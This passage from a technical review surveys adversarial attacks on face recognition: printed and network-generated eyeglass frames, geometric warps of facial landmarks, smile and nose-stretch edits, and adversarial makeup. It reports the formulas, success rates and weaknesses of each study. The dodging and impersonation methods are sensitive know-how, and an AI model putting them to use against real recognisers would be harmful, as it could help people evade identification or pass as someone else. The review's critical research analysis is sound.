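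A threshold does not prevent dodging. In five of the six dodging tests, the wearer's real identity received an average probability of 3% or less, so a system with either threshold would hardly ever have recognised the wearer.

### Face++

All these attacks were white-box. Sharif and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on the commercial service Face++, which they trained to recognise the same 10 people as the smaller classifier. The service returned the three most likely people for each submitted image, with a confidence score for each person.

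They started with randomly coloured glasses, watched how the target's rank and score changed, and adjusted the colours towards those that had worked best. If the target was not among the three names, they aimed for somebody who was, hoping the target would appear along the way. They tried four pairs of attacker and target, three times each, and every attempt succeeded. The averages for the four pairs were 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so this limit would not have stopped them.

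The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because random glasses could mislead the recogniser, which made it a fairly easy target. Each search began with 25 randomly coloured pairs of glasses. The easiest pair of people needed an average of 25 queries, which suggests that the first batch usually contained glasses that already worked. Random colours also produced successful dodges immediately for several images. The experiment used only image files, with 10 people enrolled and no threshold. Attacks on deployed products are harder, particularly when the system reports no scores.

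In another digital experiment, they tried to prevent the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used face detector, from finding a face at all. Changing pixels across the face worked for 19 of 20 photographs, but the changes averaged 16 levels and were often visible. When they first added accessories such as glasses, a wig or a winter hat to the pictures, the attack worked for all 20 with an average change of 3 levels. They did not try this in front of a camera.

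### How far the 2016 results reach

The experiment showed that a printed object can make a neural network mistake one person for a specific other person, but it gives very little idea of how often this would work elsewhere. Only three people took part, all of whom had co-written the paper. The light was steady, and they faced the camera from a set distance and tried to cooperate. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a street camera would be much harder to fool because an attacker can't control the light or the distance there.

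They also compared the printed frames only with no frames at all, so part of the success at dodging may come from wearing any bold glasses, especially because few people in the training data wore them. This is less of a concern for impersonation. Ordinary glasses may well make Bauer harder to recognise, but they would be unlikely to make the system identify him as Milla Jovovich.

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises that designers made without computation, some of them similar to the glasses, hats and makeup in earlier research. They filmed 39 people walking towards a camera at a control gate, and criticised the 2016 experiment for its fixed positions and ideal light. Some of their results contradicted earlier successes, so they suggest that the computed pattern matters more than the object that carries it. This fits the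 difference between dodging and impersonation in the 2016 tests.

The recognisers are also old. Wang and colleagues write that the frames do not work against state-of-the-art models, citing a later paper about stickers on hats. Their judgement concerns the 2016 method and doesn't rule out glasses in general. *On adversarial patches* (2019) computed an eyeglass-shaped pattern against an ArcFace recogniser. In its impersonation test, the match score was 0.65 on the photographs used to compute the pattern but only 0.36 on test photographs. An operator's threshold might well lie between these values. The pattern clearly affected the recogniser, but much of the effect was specific to the photographs used to compute it.

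Finally, Sharif and colleagues had called the frames inconspicuous without asking anyone who had not made them. They returned to this question in 2019.

### Frames designed by a network

The 2016 formula favors smooth frames, but these can still look strange. It is hard to define mathematically what makes glasses look normal. For the follow-up, Sharif and colleagues collected 8,340 pictures of real glasses from the web and trained a neural network, called a generator, to design frames that resemble them.

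The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture of frames. A second network, the discriminator, receives real and generated designs and learns to tell them apart. The generator learns from its failures, and its designs become more realistic as the discriminator gets better at spotting them. Sharif and colleagues added the face recogniser as a third network, which stays unchanged throughout. The generator then has to make this sum as small as possible:

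$$\sum_{z} \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr) \;-\; \kappa \sum_{z} S\bigl(x + G(z)\bigr)$$

Here *z* is the list of random numbers and *G(z)* is the frames made from it. *D* is the discriminator's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the frames are to be real. The first term falls as *D* rises. For impersonation, *S* is the probability of the target minus the combined probability of everyone else. *S* is subtracted, so the sum falls as the recogniser gives the target a higher probability. The constant κ sets the balance between making the frames look real and misleading the recogniser. A trained generator can produce many different designs, whereas the 2016 method computed one pattern at a time.

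They tested it on four classifiers, two built on VGG-Face and two on OpenFace, a much smaller network. For each network, one classifier recognized 10 people and the other 143. Realistic glasses without any attack had initially caused the VGG-Face classifiers to misidentify people in 8% and 27% of cases, so the researchers retrained with pictures of people wearing glasses. After that, such glasses still led to dodging in 3% to 5% of cases with VGG-Face and 14% to 22% with OpenFace, but to accidental impersonation in about 1% at most. The 2016 experiment lacked this control, although here it was done only on image files.

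All dodging attempts with the generated frames succeeded on image files. Impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts, even though success required a probability above 0.92 for the target. The frames also evaded a separate network trained to detect adversarial images.

### The generated frames in front of a camera

The same three authors wore the new frames and moved their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle, further than they had in 2016. A video of each attack yielded about 75 stills. In the table, "lab member" is a colleague enrolled in the smaller classifiers, and the last column shows how the 2016 method performed under the new conditions, without a threshold.

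| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Targets tried | Impersonation | With threshold | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, 10 | Sharif | 100% | Lab member | 1 | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| VGG-Face, 10 | Bauer | 97% | Milla Jovovich | 2 | 88% | 0% | 63% |
| VGG-Face, 10 | Bhagavatula | 96% | Brad Pitt | 1 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| VGG-Face, 143 | Sharif | 98% | Alicia Keys | 2 | 89% | 41% | 0% |
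| VGG-Face, 143 | Bauer | 100% | Ashton Kutcher | 2 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-Face, 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Daniel Radcliffe | 2 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 | Sharif | 81% | Brad Pitt | 2 | 28% | 23% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 | Bauer | 100% | Brad Pitt | 2 | 65% | 55% | 43% |
| OpenFace, 10 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Lab member | 1 | 98% | 95% | 67% |
| OpenFace, 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
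| OpenFace, 143 | Bauer | 97% | Aaron Eckhart | 4 | 99% | 25% | 92% |
| OpenFace, 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Eva Mendes | 2 | 53% | 39% | 3% |

Dodging succeeded in 97% of stills on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Almost all of the difference comes from one wearer, Sharif, for whom the older method failed completely against three recognisers and reached 36% against the fourth. For the other two wearers, the older method averaged about 95%, nearly as good as the new one.

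Impersonation averaged 68%, compared with 31% for the older method, but the 68% overstates the new method's reliability. When an attempt failed, mostly because the printer could not reproduce extreme colours in the design, the researchers tried another random target. They went through 22 targets to get the 12 results in the table. If the ten abandoned targets counted as zero, the average would be about 37%. The comparison is probably also somewhat unfair to the older method, because it used targets on which the new method had already had some success.

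The older method's average success rate fell from 68% in 2016 to 31% this time, because the head movements were larger, the recognisers had trained on glasses, and most of the targets were different. Nobody tested the effect of each change separately.

Thresholds again lowered the average impersonation success rate, from 68% to about 37%, and four of the twelve rates fell to zero. Bauer was again classified as Jovovich in 88% of images, but this time never with enough confidence to pass the threshold. The success rate fell least against the OpenFace classifier for 10 people, probably because its threshold was only 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the corresponding VGG-Face classifier. Someone who looks only at the results without a threshold would greatly overestimate the danger to a carefully configured door lock. Still, in eight of the twelve cases more than 20% of stills passed the threshold,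 which is enough to be a danger if the lock allows several attempts.

Sharif and colleagues also varied the light from about the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Frames designed to allow for such changes averaged 96% success at dodging and 61% at impersonation. Without that allowance, Sharif's own dodging success fell from 88% to 40%. The effect of head angle depended on the classifier. For the VGG-Face classifiers, turning the head 10 degrees sideways, up or down roughly halved the odds of success. For OpenFace, tilting it 10 degrees up or down tripled them.

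### Whether people notice

Sharif and colleagues tested how natural the designs looked by showing 301 people in the United States pictures of frames and asking whether each was real or designed by an algorithm. Each participant saw 15 patterns from real glasses and 15 from attacks, all on frames of the same shape.

| Pattern | Share of answers that called it real |
|---|---|
| Real glasses | 61% |
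| Generated, for image files | 49% |
| Generated, for printing | 45% |
| Generated, for use by many people | 38% |
| 2016 method, for printing | 34% |
| 2016 method, for image files | 31% |

The generated frames looked more natural than the older ones but less natural than real ones. Participants called the most convincing 14% of the printable designs real at least 60% of the time, about as often as they did the more convincing half of the real glasses.

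The participants' task was rather different from a guard's. They looked at flat pictures of empty frames, not at a person wearing them, and knew that some were artificial. A guard who isn't looking for unusual glasses might miss far more. But a pattern that looks real on a screen may look like glued-on paper from a metre away. Participants failed to recognise even the real patterns as real in 39% of answers, so the setting made everything look somewhat artificial.

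### One set of designs for many people

The attacks described above needed a new design for each wearer. Sharif and colleagues also trained generators on photographs of many people, to produce frames that help people outside the training group dodge recognition. When the training group was large, the designs became garish, so they divided the group into clusters of people with similar embeddings and trained one generator for each cluster.

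Ten frame designs, trained on 100 of the 143 enrolled people, let 92% of the remaining people dodge the VGG-Face classifier and 94% dodge the OpenFace one. Five designs trained on just five people let more than half of the rest dodge recognition. Each person counted as a success if any design in the set worked for them, so a wearer would still have to find out which one to use, ideally by testing them on the recogniser. The tests covered only dodging and used image files, and the ten-design results come from only 43 people. Impersonation with a shared design would be harder, since the design has to move many different faces towards the same target.

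An attacker who cannot test the target recogniser has to design the attack on a different one and rely on it transferring. Among successful physical dodges, 44% to 52% of those designed for VGG-Face also worked against OpenFace, but only 20% to 28% of those designed for OpenFace worked against VGG-Face. For image files, the figures were 63% to 88% and 10% to 12%, respectively. OpenFace was easier to mislead even with ordinary glasses, which probably explains some of this asymmetry. Both networks are also much weaker than current commercial products, so these rates are poor evidence about deployed systems.

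*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out that attacks with glasses and patches depend on high-quality copies that ordinary users may not be able to produce. Shops now sell "anti-facial recognition" glasses, but most of those described in PetaPixel's *These 'Anti-Facial Recognition' Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) work differently, by blocking or reflecting infrared light, which only helps against cameras that use infrared.

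## Shifted eyes, nose and mouth

Someone who can edit the image file can move facial features slightly, for instance by bringing the eyes closer together or widening the nose, without covering any of them as printed glasses do. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, computed small movements that made a recogniser give the wrong name, without adding noise or a pattern to the photographs.

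They were thinking of systems in which people submit their own photograph when they register. Someone who registers with an altered photograph might avoid recognition for years, but the operator has plenty of time to inspect the photograph, so the alteration has to look natural. The experiments did not test this use directly, because the altered photographs went to a classifier already trained to recognize each person.

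### Moving the landmarks

The attack begins with 68 automatically detected landmarks on the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. It moves each landmark $p_i$ by a horizontal distance $\Delta u_i$ and a vertical distance $\Delta v_i$:

$$p_i' = p_i + (\Delta u_i, \Delta v_i)$$

The attack then redraws the photograph so that every landmark appears in its new place. Dabouei and colleagues used a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that behaves like a thin metal sheet held at certain points, bending as little as possible between them when they move. If the nose moves down, the skin between nose and mouth contracts gradually, without a visible seam. Most pixels in the new picture correspond to places between pixels in the old one, so each takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels.

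These averages change continuously as a landmark moves, so an attacker can calculate a gradient with respect to landmark positions. This gradient shows what would happen if each landmark moved slightly sideways, up or down. It consists of 136 numbers for a face, far fewer than the 37,632 pixel values in the earlier example of adversarial noise.

The attack looks for the movements that make this expression as large as possible:

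$$J\bigl(g(x'),\, c\bigr) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\Delta u_i^2 + \Delta v_i^2\right)$$

Here *x′* is the warped photograph, *g* the recogniser, *c* the correct person and *k* the number of landmarks. The loss *J* rises as the recogniser gives the correct person a lower probability. The second term penalises landmark movement, with weight λ. Because the penalty squares the distances, moving one landmark by four pixels adds the same penalty as moving sixteen landmarks by one pixel each.

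The attack finds them by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps, applied to landmark positions instead of pixel values. It needed 2.8 steps on average when it could move all the features. The attack is white-box, since the gradient comes from inside the recogniser. It also has no target, so any wrong name counts as a success. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) therefore lists the version that moves whole features under "obfuscation", another word for dodging.

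### Moving whole features

When each landmark moves independently, a few steps can bend a mouth into a shape no real mouth has. Dabouei and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the face severely. A heavier penalty would limit the distortion but also weaken the attack, which can move only 68 landmarks.

They therefore built another version that sorts the landmarks into five groups: the jaw, the nose, the mouth, and each eye with its eyebrow. A group can only shift as a whole and stretch or shrink around its centre:

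$$P' = \alpha\,(P - \bar{p}) + \beta$$

*P* stands for the group's landmarks and $\bar{p}$ for their average position. The scale α and the new centre β each have a horizontal and a vertical component. The attack chooses α and β to match the movements given by the gradient as closely as possible.

Suppose a mouth is 40 pixels wide, and the gradient would move its left corner 1 pixel to the left and its right corner 3 pixels to the right. The average movement is 1 pixel to the right, so the whole mouth shifts by that much, and it widens from 40 to 44 pixels. The group actually has 20 landmarks. Their conflicting movements largely cancel, leaving the shift and stretch they have in common.

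Features can't rotate in this version, and both eyes keep the same size and height. Dabouei and colleagues thought these rules were enough to keep a face natural, so they set the penalty on movement to zero. But the rules only preserve the shape of each feature, so a well-formed mouth can still be too wide for the face or too far from the nose.

### Confidence near the true geometry

The attack depends on the recogniser being sensitive to the position and size of facial features. To check this, Dabouei and colleagues took correctly recognised faces from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and changed eight properties one at a time. These were the distance between the eyes, the height of the eyes, the sideways position of the nose and of the mouth, and the sizes of the jaw, mouth, nose and eyes. On average, the recogniser's confidence in the correct person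 peaked near the true value of each property and fell as the value moved away from it.

A recogniser that uses facial geometry should behave this way, but part of the peak may have other causes. The study used only faces that the recogniser got right, so the unaltered versions started with high scores. One of the two classifiers had also been trained on CASIA-WebFace, and a network tends to be most confident about pictures like those it has seen. Almost any alteration would then lower its confidence. A comparison with changes that leave the geometry alone, such as blur, would have shown how much of the fall was due to geometry.

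Dabouei and colleagues call the recogniser's response linear around the true geometry, although its confidence peaks there. They probably mean that confidence falls at a steady rate on either side. In any case, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a very gentle slope is enough to start it.

### Success by region

The recogniser was an open-source implementation of FaceNet, used as a closed-set classifier. The table shows the share of CASIA-WebFace photographs that it misidentified under each version of the attack.

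| Features moved | Landmarks moved separately | Whole features moved |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 82.50% | 89.37% |
| Eyebrows | 61.92% | 79.45% |
| Eyes | 55.59% | 83.06% |
| Mouth | 49.27% | 77.13% |
| Jaw | 12.54% | 49.26% |
| All of them | 99.86% | 99.96% |

With all features available, the average probability of the correct person fell to about 1%, so most of these were not close calls.

Moving only the nose was enough for more than four in five photographs, although the nose has just 9 landmarks, compared with 20 for the mouth and 17 for the jaw. This agrees with Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who found more of the critical pixels on the nose than anywhere else. Other regions matter more for other kinds of change. Goswami and colleagues found that covering the eyes harmed recognition most in their better photographs, and *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*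 (2025) reports that nearly all of the effect of a printed forehead patch came from the strip just above the eyebrows. The most vulnerable region also depends on the recogniser, so the table is not a general ranking of facial features.

Moving whole features worked better in every row, even though an attack that moves the nose's landmarks one by one can also produce any shift or stretch of the whole nose, and many other changes. This is probably because the version for whole features had no penalty on movement and could move them further. It took 37.6 steps on average when it moved only the jaw, compared with 8.7 for the version with the penalty. Dabouei and colleagues do not report how far the features moved in either case, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from larger changes to the face.

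### The earlier per-pixel warp

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that warping an image can mislead a network. Its attack, stAdv, computes a separate displacement for every pixel instead of using landmarks. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a slightly different place in the old one. An image of 112 by 112 pixels therefore requires 25,088 numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift for each pixel.

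With so much freedom the image could dissolve into scrambled dots, so stAdv penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

*N(p)* is the set of pixels next to pixel *p*. Shifting the entire image incurs no penalty under this formula, because neighbouring pixels move together, but tearing it incurs a large one. The landmark attack doesn't need this term because its spline is smooth by construction. It has a different penalty, which limits how far the landmarks move.

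Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. It produced the chosen wrong label in at least 98.8% of cases against undefended networks. For larger photographs, they showed 93 people an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants picked the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. However, the study asked only about realism and was not a test of faces, which can look realistic after warping but no longer look like the same person.

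On faces, Dabouei and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.18% for stAdv, almost the same as for their own attacks. But stAdv took an average of 27.2 seconds per photograph, while their attacks took 0.13 seconds when moving separate landmarks and 0.25 seconds when moving whole features. Both landmark attacks were more than 100 times faster, partly because they have fewer numbers to choose, and probably also because stAdv used a slower optimiser that searches for the best step size each time. The difference matters little to someone altering a single photograph, but more to researchers who want to warp thousands of faces for testing or training.

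### Recognisers trained on noise

Dabouei and colleagues also attacked recognisers that had gone through adversarial training, which includes images with adversarial noise and the correct labels. They tried three forms of this training and compared their attacks with stAdv and with noise from the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Noise used in training | One-step noise | stAdv | Separate landmarks | Whole features |
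|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed in one step | 19.12% | 36.96% | 54.79% | 62.03% |
| Computed on several networks | 16.27% | 33.80% | 53.59% | 61.84% |
| Computed in many steps | 18.95% | 39.15% | 55.65% | 67.43% |

Before the recognisers were trained on noise, warps fooled them almost every time. The training helped against warps, but much less than it did against noise. Dabouei and colleagues attribute this to the fact that warps target the places that matter most for identity and keep the face natural. A simpler explanation is that the recognisers were trained on noise and not on warps. Moving an edge by one pixel can greatly change the values along it while leaving the picture looking the same, so a network that has learned to tolerate small changes in pixel values may not have learned to tolerate small movements.

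The comparison also favours the warps, because one-step noise is a weak attack and its strength was capped, while the attack on whole features had no penalty on movement. The results therefore show that adversarial training on noise leaves a large gap in protection against warps, but not that warps are generally three or four times as dangerous as noise.

### When a warped face is still the same person

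All these success rates assume that the correct answer is still the original person. This is hardly in doubt with faint noise, because the picture looks unchanged, but it is less clear with a warp. The spacing and size of the features help make a face recognisable, so an attack that changes them may be changing what the recogniser is supposed to measure.

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define an adversarial image as one that people would still accept under the original label. If a photograph of Anna is warped step by step until every feature has the position and shape of Maria's, a good recogniser ought at some point to stop identifying it as Anna. The change is an error only if it happens before people would stop identifying the photograph as Anna, and an attack's success rate doesn't measure whether it does.

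Dabouei and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the warped faces still looked like the same people. Two years later, a paper from the same laboratory described the same kind of warp as a change of identity. *Robust Facial Landmark Detection via Aggregation on Geometrically Manipulated Faces* (Iranmanesh, Dabouei and colleagues, 2020) warped each photograph "to change its ID", to provide varied faces for training a landmark detector. Each new version had to lie at least a certain distance from the others in a recogniser's embedding space, so "ID" meant identity as a recogniser measures it. But if the warp also made the faces look like different people to human viewers, the classifier in the 2018 experiment was right to stop giving the original names.

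Experiments on human perception give some support to the view that these are errors. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) had 26 people arrange 232 pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked, and mark the point where they stopped looking like the same person. The participants often accepted moderately different faces as the same person. The positions of facial features, the distances between them and the ratios of those distances were all poor predictors of how different two faces looked. If people tolerate such differences, a recogniser that changes its answer after a slight shift of the nose is probably too sensitive.

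The nose, which was the easiest feature to attack, also seems to matter little in how people remember faces. In *Facial feature representations in visual working memory*, the eyes had the most weight in participants' memory of a face, followed by the mouth and eyebrows, while the nose and jaw had little. A nose warp that fools the recogniser is therefore more likely than an eye warp to have caused a genuine error.

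This evidence is indirect. Jozwik and colleagues used artificial faces of strangers that varied in shape and colouring as natural faces do, and some pairs differed so much that moderate differences may have looked small by comparison. They also found that a network trained to recognise faces was among the best predictors of people's judgements, so faces that such a network rates as very different usually look different to people too. An attack searches for exceptions to that rule, and only a test with the attacked photographs can show whether it has found them. In such a test, people would compare each original with its warped version, with real photographs of the same person on other days, and with photographs of lookalikes. Until someone does this, 99.96% is best read as an upper limit on the share of errors.

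Whether an altered face would also mislead a human matters less when someone registers with a warped photograph. The applicant has altered a photograph of themselves, and the operator wants the record to lead back to that applicant either way. The question matters a great deal for the claim that recognisers fail where people would not.

### Smiles and stretched noses

Facial expressions avoid much of this difficulty, because a smile moves the mouth and cheeks without changing who the person is. In *Amora*, Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2019) based a black-box attack on smiles. They used a generative network to make 182 faces smile in many small stages, recorded how the pixels moved, and kept the movements that misled a recogniser or cut its confidence below 60%. They then looked for patterns linking a face's appearance to the movements that worked on it. Amora expresses a new face as a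 mixture of the learned faces and combines their movements in the same proportions. Learning the patterns requires a recogniser's outputs, but not access to its internals.

The attacks targeted two closed-set classifiers, using more than 1,100 photographs of 120 people. One classifier used the VGG16 network and had 2,000 people enrolled, and the other used ResNet50 and had 1,000. Against VGG16, the success rate rose from 34% with the weakest warps to 61% with the strongest. Against ResNet50, it rose from about 1% to 60%.

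The misidentification rate stayed at 34% as the strength of the warp increased from 2 to 10, on a scale that went up to 600. If the images had 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, a warp of strength 2 would move a pixel by only about a hundredth of its width. The VGG16 classifier probably misidentified about a third of these photographs even without a warp, in which case the warps added at most 27 percentage points.

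Random warps also misled VGG16, though they usually damaged the picture more. The advantage of Amora's learned warps depends on how similarity to the original face is measured. Among the altered faces closest to the originals by one measure, Amora succeeded in 37% of cases and random warps in 3% to 5%. By another measure, Amora succeeded in 42% of cases, slightly below the best random result of 44%.

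Wang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues also tested recognisers on people who were not in the training data, which is closer to how current systems work. At one false match per thousand comparisons, the strongest warps reduced the share of genuine pairs that the ResNet50 recogniser accepted from 93.4% to 64.5%. For the VGG16 recogniser, the share fell from 94.7% to 82.7%. That is serious damage for a system that has to recognise people reliably, but most genuine pairs still matched.

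Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi (2022), in *RAF*, used three ready-made warps and no learning. The warps raised the eyebrows, added a smile or stretched the nose, and the altered photos were submitted to several recognisers, including Amazon's commercial service Rekognition. The attack often succeeded within three attempts. Stretching the nose was by far the most effective way to dodge Rekognition. It worked 184 times on one photo collection, compared with 47 for the smile and 16 for the eyebrows.

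These numbers show that simple warps can mislead a commercial product, but not how often. Kasichainula and colleagues give counts but not the number of attempts, and with some of the other recognisers a confidence of 90% could count as a successful dodge. They use "impersonation" to mean recognition as any wrong celebrity, not a chosen one. On two collections, the Rekognition counts for the smile and the eyebrows are identical for dodging and impersonation, which suggests that the same results were counted twice or copied by mistake.

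Work on warps has continued for other kinds of image. *STBA* (2024), for example, attacks general image classifiers by estimating a per-pixel warp from repeated queries. As far as their published designs show, none of the three face experiments used an ArcFace recogniser with a strict threshold, so that would be an obvious next test for faces.

Such a system would also align the warped face by its landmarks before computing an embedding, which cancels any movement of the face as a whole. Alignment cannot correct a nose that has shifted relative to the eyes, but if the attack has moved the landmarks used for alignment, the rest of the face moves too, in a way the attack was not designed to account for. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) found a related weakness in tests of protective noise, where the images were prepared the same way for designing the noise and for evaluating it. Two common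 face detectors placed the landmarks 3.24 pixels apart on the same photographs, more than the tested protection had moved them. Dabouei and colleagues do not describe realigning the faces after the warp, so their success rates may not carry over to a system that does.

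## Makeup and generated edits to the face

Paint and makeup change the face before the camera records it, so they don't require access to the image file, as warping a photograph does. Artists tried them against face recognition well before anyone printed eyeglass frames for that purpose. Around 2010, Adam Harvey and others began combining bold face paint with asymmetric hairstyles, and sometimes with infrared lights in glasses or clothing. The style became known as computer vision dazzle, or CV dazzle.

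The makeup and hairstyling were meant to stop software from finding a face at all. Older detectors such as Viola-Jones compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a picture. The eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. A dark block on one cheek and a lock of hair across the nose disrupt these comparisons, so the detector misses the face and the recogniser has no face to compare.

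CV dazzle face paint had some success against the detectors in common use at the time, but newer detectors are much better at detecting unusual faces. The paint also attracts people's attention. A guard watching a screen can pick out a painted face immediately, and protesters who wore CV dazzle found it hard to blend into a crowd.

### Makeup that people would overlook

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, looked for makeup that would mislead a recogniser without attracting attention. They argue that hats and glasses are a poor disguise at an airport, where staff often ask people to take them off. Earlier studies had found that ordinary makeup makes recognition less accurate, but the researchers had not chosen the makeup to defeat a recogniser.

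The attack is black-box. Guetta and colleagues designed the makeup on FaceNet, whose internals they could use, and hoped that it would transfer to the ArcFace recogniser in their test system. They first needed to know which parts of a particular face mattered most to FaceNet. For this they adapted the triplet loss, a formula that developers use to train recognisers:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + m\bigr)$$

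Here *f* turns an image into an embedding, *a* is the photograph to disguise, *p* is another photograph of the same person, *n* is a photograph of a stranger, and *m* is a constant. Lowering this loss moves the embedding of *a* away from that of *p* and towards that of *n*. In normal training the two distances have the opposite signs, so lowering the loss brings the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together.

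The gradient of this loss shows how strongly each pixel affects the result, and Guetta and colleagues displayed it as a heatmap over the face. They added digital makeup by hand to the area with the strongest values and tested the new image on FaceNet. If FaceNet still recognised the person, they computed a new heatmap and added more makeup. They stopped as soon as FaceNet failed to recognise the person, because further makeup would have looked less natural.

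People therefore used the heatmap to decide where the makeup should go, and chose the colours and shapes themselves. They kept to conventional techniques such as eyeshadow, blush and contouring, in everyday colours. This method is much looser than the one used for the printed frames, where an optimiser set the colour of every pixel. It suits makeup because a person applying it with a brush could not reproduce an exact pattern of pixels.

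### Twenty people in a corridor

Ten men and ten women, all aged 20 to 28, took part. The system's watchlist included two frontal photographs of each of them, along with everyone in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of several thousand people. A makeup artist copied the digital design onto each participant's face. Each participant walked along a corridor past two cameras that differed in angle and lighting, once without makeup, once with the chosen makeup and once with random makeup.

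The random makeup, which also looked natural, served as a control. It was slightly more colourful on average than the chosen makeup. If any makeup of that strength could hide a face, both kinds should have worked about equally well.

In digital photographs, the ArcFace recogniser identified all 20 people with random makeup and none with the chosen makeup. For the corridor, the table shows the average share of frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant.

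| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Chosen makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The chosen makeup had a consistent effect. The system did not recognise 12 of the 20 participants in any frame, and the highest recognition rate for any participant was 5.22%. The effect of random makeup varied widely. One woman's rate fell from 34.74% to 4.39%, while three participants' rates rose slightly.

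The system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames, which made false alarms less likely. Reducing recognition from half the frames of a short walk to 1% would therefore prevent an alarm. The chosen makeup kept every participant below seven recognised frames at both cameras.

These conditions made dodging fairly easy, though. The system missed the participants in more than half of the frames even without makeup, so many of the scores must already have been close to the threshold or below it. The threshold was strict. Guetta and colleagues set it at a cosine distance of 0.42, which is 1 minus the score, so a match needed a score of at least 0.58. A lower score threshold would have missed fewer bare faces and probably fewer made-up ones, but it is impossible to tell how many without the scores.

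The random control also has a weakness, because Guetta and colleagues matched the two kinds of makeup by colourfulness, while contouring works mainly by making parts of the face lighter or darker. The chosen makeup could have changed the apparent shape of the face more than the random makeup did, even though it was less colourful. If so, the disguise would be no less effective, but heavy contouring in arbitrary places might work better than the control suggests.

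Guetta and colleagues also say that natural makeup will not raise suspicion, but they did not ask observers whether it did. A professional helped the participants, who wore makeup designed for their own faces. An attacker without such help might do worse.

### Makeup drawn by a network

Yin and colleagues' *Adv-Makeup*, also from 2021, uses a neural network to draw the makeup. It adds eye shadow to impersonate a chosen person on recognisers whose internals the attacker does not know. For the physical version, they attached the eye shadow to the skin around a volunteer's eye as a tattoo patch. Guetta and colleagues consider the patch too conspicuous, as they do hats and glasses.

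Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, used makeup that covered the whole face and was applied by hand. Their generator is part of a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to translate between two kinds of picture without matched examples. One network adds makeup to a bare face and the other removes it. Two discriminators check whether the results look real. Training also requires a face to be nearly unchanged after makeup is added and then removed, which discourages the generator from drawing a different person.

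To turn this into an attack, Lin and colleagues added a term that measures how well the recogniser still identifies the wearer:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Bigl(Z_{\text{own}} - \max_{i \neq \text{own}} Z_i,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

*Z* is the set of scores that a closed-set classifier gives the enrolled people before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference is positive while the wearer's own score is the highest and negative once someone else's is higher. The generator lowers the difference until another person's score leads by κ, beyond which a larger lead brings no further benefit. With a larger κ, the attack can lose more of its effect when the digital design is applied as real makeup and still succeed.

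People cannot apply makeup with the precision of a printer, so Lin and colleagues blurred the generated makeup before passing it to the classifier. This kept the attack from depending on sharp edges or exact positions. The total-variation term in the formula for printed frames had a similar purpose.

The researchers tested the makeup on a VGG-16 classifier trained to recognize eight members of their laboratory, and they had full access to its internals. In a video of one member wearing the makeup, the classifier never identified the person correctly, and it misidentified them as one colleague in 34% of the frames. A closed-set classifier must match every face to someone in its set, so this is weaker evidence than a match above a threshold. Some attempts to impersonate a chosen colleague failed.

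The text of the paper gives the attack "accuracies" of 84% and 96%. According to the figure caption, these are the shares of frames in which two versions of the classifier recognised the attacker as himself. They make sense as a baseline without the attack, and a fall from 84% to zero would be a successful dodge, but neither number is the success rate of the makeup.

Lin and colleagues also noticed that the generated makeup could include features of the target, such as eyeglasses. The generator evidently learned to copy whatever made the target easy to recognise, even things that are not part of the face.

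### Changing one attribute at a time

A generative model can alter much more than makeup. Many models turn a face into internal features and then turn those features back into a picture. Changing the features can add a smile, glasses or a fringe while the rest of the face stays roughly the same. An attacker can search these edits for one that brings the face's embedding close enough to the target's for the system to mistake one person for the other.

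SemanticAdv, by Qiu and colleagues, was an early attack of this type. It changes a single attribute and tries another if the result does not mislead the recogniser. Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, object that this ignores which attributes matter for each face. Glasses, for example, may change one person's embedding a great deal and another's very little.

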